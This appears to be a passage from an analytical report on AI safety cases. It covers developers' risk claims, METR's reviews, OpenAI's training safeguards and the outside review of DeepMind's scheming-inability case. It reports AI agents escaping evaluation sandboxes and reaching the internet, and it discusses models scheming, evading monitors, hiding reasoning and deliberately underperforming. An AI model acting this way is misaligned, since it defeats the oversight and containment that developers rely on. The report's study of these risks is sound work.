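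OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the Critical finding. That sequence is consistent with the 2025 text only if the company had by then specified safeguards to a Critical standard. The case for releasing Astra therefore rests on a claim about its safeguards. Customers can use the capability finding to judge how much damage a safeguard failure could do.

When a developer says a model is "treated as High as a precaution", it is applying the High measures without claiming that the model has High capability, so no capability test can refute the statement. A critic would have to show that the company left out something that High requires. For cybersecurity, the requirements are security controls, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The developer has to establish "Critical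 not reached" separately, because the statement sets no upper limit on the model's capability, though readers may assume it does.

### "Very low" risk

A risk claim covers more than a capability claim because it also depends on what the model tends to do and whether safeguards would stop it. RobotCorp stated its risk as a number. A label such as "very low" is less precise, since one reader may take it to mean one chance in a hundred and another may take it to mean one in ten thousand.

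As with RobotCorp's target, a record without harm doesn't show which of these readings is right. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% on the first reading and 99.99% on the second, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.01. If "very low" covers everything under 1%, the risk could also rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 without any change of label. Anthropic gave more information than the label by adding that Sonnet 5's risk was higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, but readers still can't tell how much higher.

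Critics have to test a claim of this kind through its premises. Anthropic's argument about Opus 5 has three:

1. Fable 5 poses very low alignment risk.
2. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5.
3. Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties.

The first premise depends on evidence about another model, so the case for Opus 5 can weaken without any new evidence about Opus 5 itself. The second premise would be misleading if Opus 5 were weaker on average but better at something that matters for sabotage, such as hiding its actions from a monitor. A single confirmed example of a new kind of misbehaviour would refute the third premise.

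Anthropic's card for Opus 5, which describes Fable 5, dates from July. Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to the company's August risk report and to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anyone relying on the July card would need to check whether Anthropic would still describe Fable 5 in the same terms.

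### What METR saw and what it concluded

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the reviewers could judge what the public version left out. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

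The review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows that an outside endorsement has its own scope. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and then a revised version received from Anthropic on 3 March. It expected the public report to match the March version in content, though perhaps not in exact wording, and promised another review if any changes materially affected its opinions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though the reviewers thought more analysis would improve the report in some places. They had again seen an unredacted version and other materials.

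METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. METR again wrote an original and an updated review, and the updated one took into account changes that Anthropic was expected to make. Even so, METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". The reviewers had also seen material that Anthropic did not publish.

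The reviewers rejected the argument as inadequate, but its conclusion could still be true. Because the developer carries the burden of proof in a safety case, a manager who had planned to rely on the "very low" rating would have to treat the level of risk as an open question.

METR's approval of one report does not guarantee that the next one is sound. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of the August 2026 report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report, and he recommended that it at least request one next time.

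### OpenAI's plan for safety cases in training

System cards appear at release, but a model can cause harm long before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems. In its September guidelines on training, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

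The Indian Express reported that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and neither internal nor external deployment. They recommend measures of three kinds:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks. They should track whether it recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions there.
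- **Containment.** Developers should use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models work, and repair any gaps.
- **Monitoring.** Live monitors should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm. Developers should store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

These practices are sensible, and an auditor could check most of them. They don't yet make a safety case as Buhl and colleagues define it, because they describe what the developer does and set no limit on the harm that may result. A company could follow every recommendation and still not know whether its chance of losing control of a run was one in a hundred or one in a million. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practices.

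### Separate reviews for research, internal use and release

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach to the whole life of a model. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Each review assesses the model and the safeguards around it. An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

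The stages need separate reviews because OpenAI gives a different reason for expecting safety at each one. During research, it makes a safeguard claim, relying mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains models without an internet connection, inside several layers of isolation.

Most of that claim no longer holds once employees start using the model for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and relies more on alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. Before employees get access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. Evidence that a sandbox contained the model during training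 would contribute little to this second review.

External release brings in users who deliberately look for ways to cause harm. For such a release, OpenAI runs further evaluations, re-examines the alerts from internal use, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, arranges outside testing. After release, it also looks for patterns of misuse across several accounts.

Developers sometimes run models in more demanding configurations than the ones they release to the public. OpenAI, for example, said it had set 10,000 agents to work together on a famous mathematical problem. Readers would learn little about that arrangement from a system card about one agent serving one customer, which is another reason to give research its own review.

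An incident at OpenAI on 20 September shows why containment claims need precise wording. An agent in training exploited a configuration error and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began looking into it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. The incident refuted the claim that the agent could not reach the internet. It supported the narrower claim that monitors would notice a breach, but the response was slow. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

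OpenAI now says that it can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of a person or an automatic system giving the order. If detection took 15 minutes, a model would have 15 minutes and 35 seconds to act, even if the order were given immediately after detection. The company now stops work automatically when it detects internet access, which should remove most of the delay that followed detection in September.

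### Outside assessors for training and internal use

OpenAI has also invited outsiders to examine the stages before release. On 16 November, it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. As Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI said that the first assessments would complement its own safety cases. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining four claims:

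1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The value of the third claim depends on the fourth, because if monitors couldn't detect the reasoning behind an attempt, finding no attempts would be weak evidence that none had occurred. A confirmed attempt would refute the third claim, but it could support the fourth if monitors had caught it by reading the model's reasoning.

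The assessors will work under restrictions. Apollo has agreed to report the questions it could not assess, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objected that OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The assessors can still produce a useful finding under these terms, but a report of "no evidence of subversion" should list what they asked for and did not get.

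### Can partial safety cases improve decisions?

A high-assurance safety case shows that a very powerful model is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Some safety researchers doubt that any company will produce one in time. One obstacle is that tests may not rule out scheming. Suppose every test goes well, but a careful reviewer still sees a 5% chance that the model is scheming. If the company wants the risk of catastrophe from scheming to be below 0.5%, it must also show that its controls would stop at least nine out of ten scheming models from causing one, even though the model may be better than the company's staff at finding flaws in those controls. The company would also need to protect the model's weights from the most capable state hackers, which could take years.

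Commercial pressure strengthens the objection. A company that waited for a complete case might fall far behind less careful rivals, so its leaders would probably go ahead without one, and might even believe that this was safer for the world. The critics conclude that researchers should put less effort into evidence that could only complete a favourable case, and more into tests that would make danger clear to outsiders.

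OpenAI accepts much of the premise, since it calls safety cases an aspiration, but it argues that the work is useful before it is complete. IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, its safety-case process requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slows releases but gives the company more confidence when it proceeds. A partial case can also show a manager which assumption lacks evidence, as RobotCorp's draft did.

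The events of 2026 give this defence only limited support. OpenAI paused training twice, but because of a capability finding and security incidents, not because of a gap in a written safety case. Anthropic revised its reports while METR was reviewing them, which shows that review can improve a document but not that it changed a decision about a model. OpenAI has now said that it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. Outsiders will be able to check that commitment once OpenAI publishes the standard and says, before a training run begins, which missing evidence would stop it.

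## What did outside reviewers find when they examined a published safety case?

Six outside reviewers have examined in detail the safety case that RobotCorp had hoped to reuse, in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues set out the argument in May 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, and the reviewers reported on it in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

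### The argument

Google DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini's aims were good. It supposed that they might be bad and argued that the model lacked the skills to act on them. As the reviewers reconstruct it, the argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

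Stealth is the ability to act against the overseers' wishes without their noticing. Situational awareness, in the company's account, involves knowing facts about language models and how people deploy and oversee them, using those facts to reach a goal, and looking for more of them. If H stands for severe harm, S for sufficient stealth and A for sufficient awareness, the argument runs:

- H requires both S and A.
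- The model lacks S, or it lacks A.
- Therefore the model cannot cause H.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the reviewers objected to the "or" in the second premise because it makes the case depend on the first. If severe harm required only one of the two abilities, a model that lacked the other could still cause it. They recommended that Google DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities, so that the conclusion would hold even then.

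The company supported the first branch by comparing AI systems with human employees and citing published expert opinion. It supported the second with sixteen tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

### How the reviewers worked

Each reviewer gave the project about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, which structures a safety case as linked claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers then search the case for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The developer should answer these until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The reviewers in this project set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset the bias of people defending their own work.

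Google DeepMind had little involvement in the review. It clarified the meaning of the top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no hazard analysis or system description beyond what the company had published, so they wrote their own. They believe that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before doing anything else. Taken together, the team's notes from the first week of reading already contained most of its later findings, and the members with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more of them.

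### Five gaps in the scope

The reviewers first tried to establish what the top-level claim covered, and found five things that Google DeepMind had not made clear.

Google DeepMind's documents give conflicting signs about whether the safety case supported the release of Gemini 2.5. The model card cites the case and reports that an experimental version from March 2025 had not reached the company's alert threshold for dangerous capabilities, but the safety framework published that September describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers also could not tell which risks the case was meant to cover. The text discusses harm through scheming, while the argument diagram makes the broader claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Read literally, this would include a misaligned model that did damage without hiding anything, and perhaps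 one used by a malicious employee.

**The safety property.** The paper does not define "severe harm". A separate Google DeepMind paper from 2025 had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Under that description, a self-driving car crash would not count and human extinction would, but the paper left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that although society has no agreed threshold, the developer must say what scale of harm its own claim covers. They needed a definition to proceed, so they drew on British government guidance on security risks and New York's law on frontier models, and counted an incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

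"AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. The reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic internal deployment, with eleven components that included the people who assign tasks and approve results. Google DeepMind mainly tested one of these components, the language model. This matters most for situational awareness, because a system prompt or a stored memory can give a model facts that it failed to discover for itself in a test.

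The claim applied to "internal deployment", which might mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. The paper does not specify which teams would use the model, for what work or under what oversight. The claim would need much stronger evidence if the model could change software that runs on billions of devices than if it only served a few hundred researchers.

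Google DeepMind expected the case to hold for the near future, including for immediate successors to the model within four months, but did not tie that period to anything measurable. The reviewers thought this especially risky because the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and the company was working to improve them. Planning, creativity and a grasp of what other people believe make an assistant more useful, but they also make deception easier. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it and which changes to the model or its deployment would require a new assessment.

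The missing definition of severe harm is the most damaging of the five gaps, because nobody can test the first branch of the argument without it. The failure to say how long the claim holds would have been the easiest to fix, because the company already had test scores and pass marks and could have named the score at which it would withdraw the claim.

### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

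Google DeepMind set the bar at "top human-level" stealth because, it argued, ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company they work for. An AI system under comparable oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as those people to do the same. The diagram labels the evidence for this step "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning in the text, with no worked examples.

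The reviewers offered two counterexamples. The first was a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. The second was Knight Capital's faulty software deployment in 2012. In both cases, a single change passed the ordinary controls and did enormous damage without anyone needing to be skilled at concealment.

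Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike clearly exceeds that threshold, so the argument depends mainly on that case.

A defender of Google DeepMind could answer that both events were accidents, whereas the company's premise concerns sabotage. The strength of this answer depends on how the premise is worded. In the diagram, it is that humans subject to default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", with no mention of intent. CrowdStrike's engineers presumably worked under some such oversight, so the accident refutes the premise as written. But the argument needs only a narrower premise, that people who *try* to cause severe harm will fail unless they are exceptionally stealthy. An accident can't directly refute this, because nobody was trying to cause harm.

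The CrowdStrike outage does weaken the narrower premise, though, because it shows that a flaw able to cause severe harm can get through a real company's controls. A saboteur would need to create such a flaw on purpose and make it look like an honest mistake, which may be harder than it sounds. Engineers release many updates, and the outage was the rare one that slipped through and did great damage, so it gives little idea of how often a deliberate attempt would succeed. But Google DeepMind had claimed that such an attempt would require top human-level skill, and that claim has no visible support after the accident.

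The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks, because few employees want to destroy their employer and those who do can expect to be punished. British guidance on insider threats, which Barrett and colleagues compared with RobotCorp's draft, lists motivation, capability and opportunity as preconditions of malicious behaviour. A low rate of sabotage among people may therefore reflect their motives as much as the quality of the oversight. Google DeepMind's argument assumes a model that already has the motive, so the part of the record explained by people's motives doesn't support it.

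A case in which someone meant to deceive an employer and succeeded without extraordinary skill would test the premise better than either software accident. The reviewers briefly mention one possible example, the French bank Société Générale, where a trader's concealed bets led to losses of billions of euros in 2008. They list it among cases that did not involve top human-level covert behaviour, but do not analyse how skilled the concealment was.

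The other half of the first branch, that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, rests on what the company called expert consensus. The reviewers checked the two works it cited. One, by Cotra, supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but does not establish how much. The other, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that require no awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its trainers score it. These failures are counterexamples if the top-level claim is as broad as the diagram's wording, but if it covers only scheming, they fall outside it and the objection is much weaker.

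### An inability claim that depended on oversight

Google DeepMind presented its argument as an inability case. Such a case should hold even when nobody monitors the model, but this one can't because of its comparison with employees.

Suppose that s is the model's level of stealth, and that θ(o) is the lowest level that would get a harmful action past oversight o. The company's claim is then:

s < θ(o)

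The stealth tests estimate s. Google DeepMind set θ(o) at top human level by assuming that its AI systems would face oversight at least as strong as its employees do. If the oversight is weaker, θ(o) falls, and a model with the same test scores may exceed it. With no oversight, θ(o) is zero and the claim fails for every model, even one with little stealth ability, because nobody is monitoring it.

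The April reviewers had noticed this confusion on their first reading and listed it among the points they would have developed with more time. Barrett and colleagues classed the document as a safeguard case in August 2026 because of the same point.

Google DeepMind stated the assumption in the diagram and listed reasons it might fail: AI systems act faster than people, produce more code than reviewers can read, and may get weaker oversight because strong oversight costs money. The outside reviewers understood that the company had deliberately worded the top-level claim broadly, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was aligned. But the case did not describe that oversight. It did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down, and it included no measurements of how often reviewers catch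 a harmful change.

The label affects what a manager has to check. A manager who relies on an inability claim has to watch for more capable models, while one who relies on a safeguard claim must also notice when a team drops a review step to save time. Barrett and colleagues withdrew the assumption that a human reviewer could outmatch the agent from RobotCorp's draft, because no measurement was relevant to it. Four of the ten recorded objections to the draft's oversight argument then no longer applied.

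### What the tests supported

For the second branch, the reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In symbols, with E for the evidence and C for the claim, they considered the ratio

P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

A ratio close to 1 means the evidence barely bears on the claim. The reviewers graded the support in words instead of publishing figures, because the probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlap. They judged that the five stealth tests differed greatly in value.

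| Stealth test | What it examines | Reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Covering tracks | Concealing a forbidden action from start to finish | Informative; the model did poorly |
| Classifier evasion | Getting prohibited content past an automated monitor | Informative; the model did poorly |
| Strategic rule-breaking | Covert action over a long task | Limited value, since a poor planner would also fail |
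| Oversight pattern | Behaviour in relation to patterns of oversight | Weak evidence against the company's claim |
| Decision sabotage | Covertly steering a person's decision | Weak evidence against the company's claim |

In the decision test, models swayed people's choices between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. The reviewers thought this measured persuasion at least as much as stealth, but the result is still awkward for a claim of inability. Google DeepMind also compared the model with people who attempted the same tasks. Barrett and colleagues note that this comparison went against the claim on two of the five tasks, and the human baselines were few and noisy. Google DeepMind had advised readers to take the baselines "with a pinch of salt".

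The reviewers counted the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct tests, because nine of them required the model to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved a broken tool and information in log files. A model that understands its situation well enough might still fail all eleven because it gives up easily or handles tools badly.

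The reviewers concluded that both sets of tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model had behaved on these tasks. They found only weak support for the claims the safety case needed, that Gemini lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in actual use. Part of this difference comes from problems that affect proxy tests in general, including the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms.

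### How harsh is the verdict?

The reviewers judged the paper by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system that could cause severe harm, and found important gaps. They described these gaps as typical of the field rather than specific to Google DeepMind. If the paper was meant as research, some of the criticisms are irrelevant, because nobody expects a research paper to include a hazard log or a signed acceptance of the remaining risk. But this defence is harder to accept in full because the model card cites the paper, and readers of a model card are looking for reasons to trust a product.

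The paper also deserves credit for being explicit enough to criticise in detail. A developer that had published only a sentence about "very low" risk would have given the reviewers far less to object to. The reviewers called the paper's tests thoughtful, commended the decision to release them openly, and found the argument unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models. Google DeepMind had already noted ten of the twenty defeaters in the reviewers' detailed list, but left them unanswered. It stated that the case would hold for the near future without estimating the risk these defeaters posed or explaining why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers were aware that such criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases at all.

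### The assurance community's wider criticism

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, find similar faults across the literature on frontier safety cases. They point out that engineers in other industries begin by defining the system and listing its hazards. The engineers then remove each hazard if they can, reduce its likelihood or severity if they can't, and record who has accepted the remaining risk. They use the safety case to explain and justify that work. A frontier safety case that addresses only the release decision comes too late to influence the model's development. A developer who started earlier might change the training data to limit what the model learns about weapons, or reject an architecture that would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

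They also object to presenting evidence for a claim without arguing why it supports the claim. In one published framework, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack is followed directly by test results. The reviewers of the Gemini case found the same omission. Google DeepMind cited its scores as evidence that the tasks reflect real scheming ability, but did not explain why the scores show this.

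Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a document merely confirms a decision already made. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to the track record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers lose this justification if they borrow the name but leave out the methods that produced the record.

This is persuasive up to a point, but the older methods don't transfer easily. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative techniques will be hard to apply to systems as unpredictable as frontier models. For extremely severe risks, they suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop adding protections once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But they also observe that an existential catastrophe would seem to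 be infinitely severe. In that case, any reduction in its probability is worth any finite cost, and the company could never stop adding protections under this principle. The top-level goal in their own worked example is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", which on its face includes neither a probability nor an end date.

The reviewers also call the field's work immensely influential and its evaluation methods rigorous. They mostly criticize what surrounds the tests.

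### Why publish an incomplete safety case?

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in August 2024 why it would publish "sketches" of safety cases that it knew to be incomplete. This explanation predates the York criticism but addresses part of it.

AISI's first reason was that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. The available methods all depended on unsolved research problems, so an author would have to assume the results of future experiments. AISI wanted to start well before full cases were needed, so that researchers could identify missing evidence in time to gather it. It also noted that experts disagree widely about both the risks and the remedies, and thought a published sketch would give them something specific to debate.

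The institute wanted the sketches to be detailed, even if that meant guessing. For example, a sketch of how a company might contain an untrusted model should specify the setting, the controls and what the people attacking those controls are allowed to try. Guessed details make a sketch less widely applicable, but other people can check it for flaws more easily than a high-level argument. The Gemini review supports this, since the reviewers could tie most of their objections to a particular claim or step in Google DeepMind's diagram.

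AISI expected full safety cases to combine capability tests with evidence about the setting in which a model is used and the company that runs it. This overlaps with what Feakins and colleagues ask for. However, they also consider it essential to have a record of decisions made throughout a model's development. A sketch of an argument for one safety method can't provide that record, and only the developer could keep it.

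AISI also warned readers not to expect high confidence from its 2024 sketches. The Gemini case shows why such a warning should accompany the document, because a model card can cite an exploratory argument in the same way as a finished one. The reviewers ask developers to state whether a safety case is meant to justify deployment, sketch a method or report exploratory research.

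## How far does a test result reach beyond the test?

The reviewers of the Gemini case accepted that the model had done badly on certain stealth tasks, but doubted that this showed it lacked the stealth to do harm in real use. Any safety claim based on tests has this problem, because it covers cases that nobody tested. The developer has to infer from the tested cases to all similar cases, then to the cases the model will meet in deployment, and finally from the measured task to the capability or harm that the claim names. A larger sample helps only with the first of these inferences.

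### From the sample to similar cases

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of this length would occur less than 5% of the time. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the exact formula, which gives these sample sizes:

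| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A single failure raises the requirement for the last row from 29,956 trials to about 47,400 at 95% confidence.

The bound is per trial, so its meaning depends on what counts as one trial. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the assessment of the computer system that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station used a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, so a tester could simulate one demand after another. RobotCorp's target in Barrett and colleagues' example is also 1 in 10,000, but one trial there is a whole quarter's work. If the agent made 1,000 code changes a quarter and any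 of them could cause the harm, the failure rate per change would have to be about 1 in 10 million, and showing this would take about 30 million clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 prompts contain much less information than 30,000 separate prompts, because a model that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the next. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automated evaluator for false alarms and found none among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each set of conditions gave no false alarms in 54 cases and a tighter limit of 5.4%, but the paper presents that count only as descriptive because the cases reuse the same components. The paper also states that its result doesn't cover kinds of component that were absent from the test.

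A developer can save trials by testing two safeguards separately and multiplying their failure rates, but only if the safeguards fail independently. *R-BED* does not allow anyone to assume this without evidence. Suppose each of two monitors catches all of 299 attacks, which puts each miss rate below 1 in 100. If the monitors fail independently, multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000 after only 598 trials. Otherwise, the chance that both fail can be as high as the smaller of their separate miss rates, for which the bound is still 1 in 100. A request disguised well enough to fool one monitor may well fool the other.

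Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the model's harm rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. In the first comparison, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure would be, contrary to the common view that benchmarks can only reveal danger. But once the harm rate falls below about 1 in 70,000, even a clean run of 100,000 prompts cannot double the odds in favour of a rate half as high. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

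Developers fix the failures they find, but still have to worry about the kinds they haven't found. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that the next session will contain a failure unlike any seen so far. They adapt a method that ecologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. Their bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. With an ordinary bound, a developer who recalculates after every session and stops when the result looks good gets many chances to pass by luck. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their method gave tighter bounds than the standard estimator. The guarantee assumes that the test sessions come from the same distribution as real use, or that the developer knows how the two differ.

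### From similar cases to deployment

The assumption that test cases match real use has a long history in software engineering, where the "operational profile" describes how often each kind of input occurs in operation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires testers to generate each case with the probability it has in operation. Benchmark designers often don't attempt this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a finding that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever cases were easy to get.

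Suppose that a share w of deployment cases is unlike anything in the tests, and that p is the upper bound for the remaining cases. Nobody has evidence about the untested share, so a cautious reader has to allow for the possibility that the model fails every time there. The bound for deployment as a whole is then

(1 − w)p + w.

With p = 0.0001 and one unfamiliar case in a thousand (w = 0.001), this comes to about 0.0011, or eleven times the target of 1 in 10,000. We can then no longer conclude from the 29,956 trials that the model meets the target.

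Running more trials of the same kind lowers p but does not change w, because the extra trials come from the part of deployment that the developer already understands. Even if infinitely many clean trials brought p to zero, the bound would still be 0.001, ten times the target.

A few hundred trials on unfamiliar cases can lower the bound on the total failure rate more than a million more trials of the old kind. If the developer can identify the unfamiliar cases and run 299 of them without a failure, the failure rate among them is below 1 in 100. These cases then add at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 to the total, which falls to about 0.00011, close to the target. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the two together hold with at least 90%.

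Unfamiliar cases are hard to find. Li and colleagues extend their method to known differences between testing and use. For example, if database work makes up half of real sessions but only a tenth of test sessions, the developer can give the test sessions that involve databases more weight. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of session that the tests never include. The share of unfamiliar sessions, w, is also unknown beforehand. A developer could estimate it by sampling records of real use and counting the sessions unlike anything in the tests, but the rule of 3/n applies to this count too. Showing that w is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sampled sessions with no unfamiliar ones, and a new product has no such records.

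Even good records describe only past users. People looking for jailbreaks change their requests when the old ones stop working, so effective safeguards can increase the share of unfamiliar cases. A claim about misuse based on a random sample of last month's traffic therefore needs support from testers who are trying to break the model.

### From the task to the claim

Even with a perfect sample of deployment, a developer could measure the wrong thing. In psychology, a construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, and a test has construct validity if its score reflects that attribute. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, warns that a high score on a test without construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that repeating the test does not solve this problem, because a benchmark can give the same score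 every time while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover.

Safety is especially hard to measure with a test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety scores as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Benchmark designers first represent an abstract idea such as harmlessness by a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number. Either step can leave out part of the original idea.

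One remedy is to check whether tests of the same attribute agree and whether tests of different attributes diverge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It notes that the approach is circular, because few if any existing benchmarks have passed such a check and a new benchmark may therefore agree with an old one that is itself invalid.

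Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a public comparison of language models. It includes four sets of prompts that might measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Nearly every model passed nearly every prompt in three of the sets, so only the fourth, HarmBench, was still useful for distinguishing between models. The study tested whether one underlying tendency could account for the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts. If it could, a single number for each model, together with the difficulty of each prompt, should predict which prompts the model would pass.

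Researchers hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and tried to predict them. The best method that assumed a single tendency behind the results had an error of 0.322 (lower is better). Assuming separate tendencies for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. The HarmBench score therefore seems to combine several tendencies. The researchers restrict this finding to the models in the HELM Safety release they used.

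The mix of prompts in a test matters for a propensity claim. HarmBench has 100 prompts about copyright and 56 about chemical or biological harm. A model that fails every copyright prompt and passes everything else would score 75%. So would a model that passes every copyright prompt but fails 100 others, including all 56 on chemical and biological harm, yet only the first model would refuse to help with a weapon. The score can support a claim about the average over HarmBench's prompts, but a claim about weapons requires the results for the weapons prompts. Because there are so few of these, even passing all 56 would only show that the failure rate is below about 5%.

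### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation can undermine a claim that a model can't do something, even when the test measures the right task. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers elicit the harm, score the answers and choose their samples, and on which threat they have in mind.

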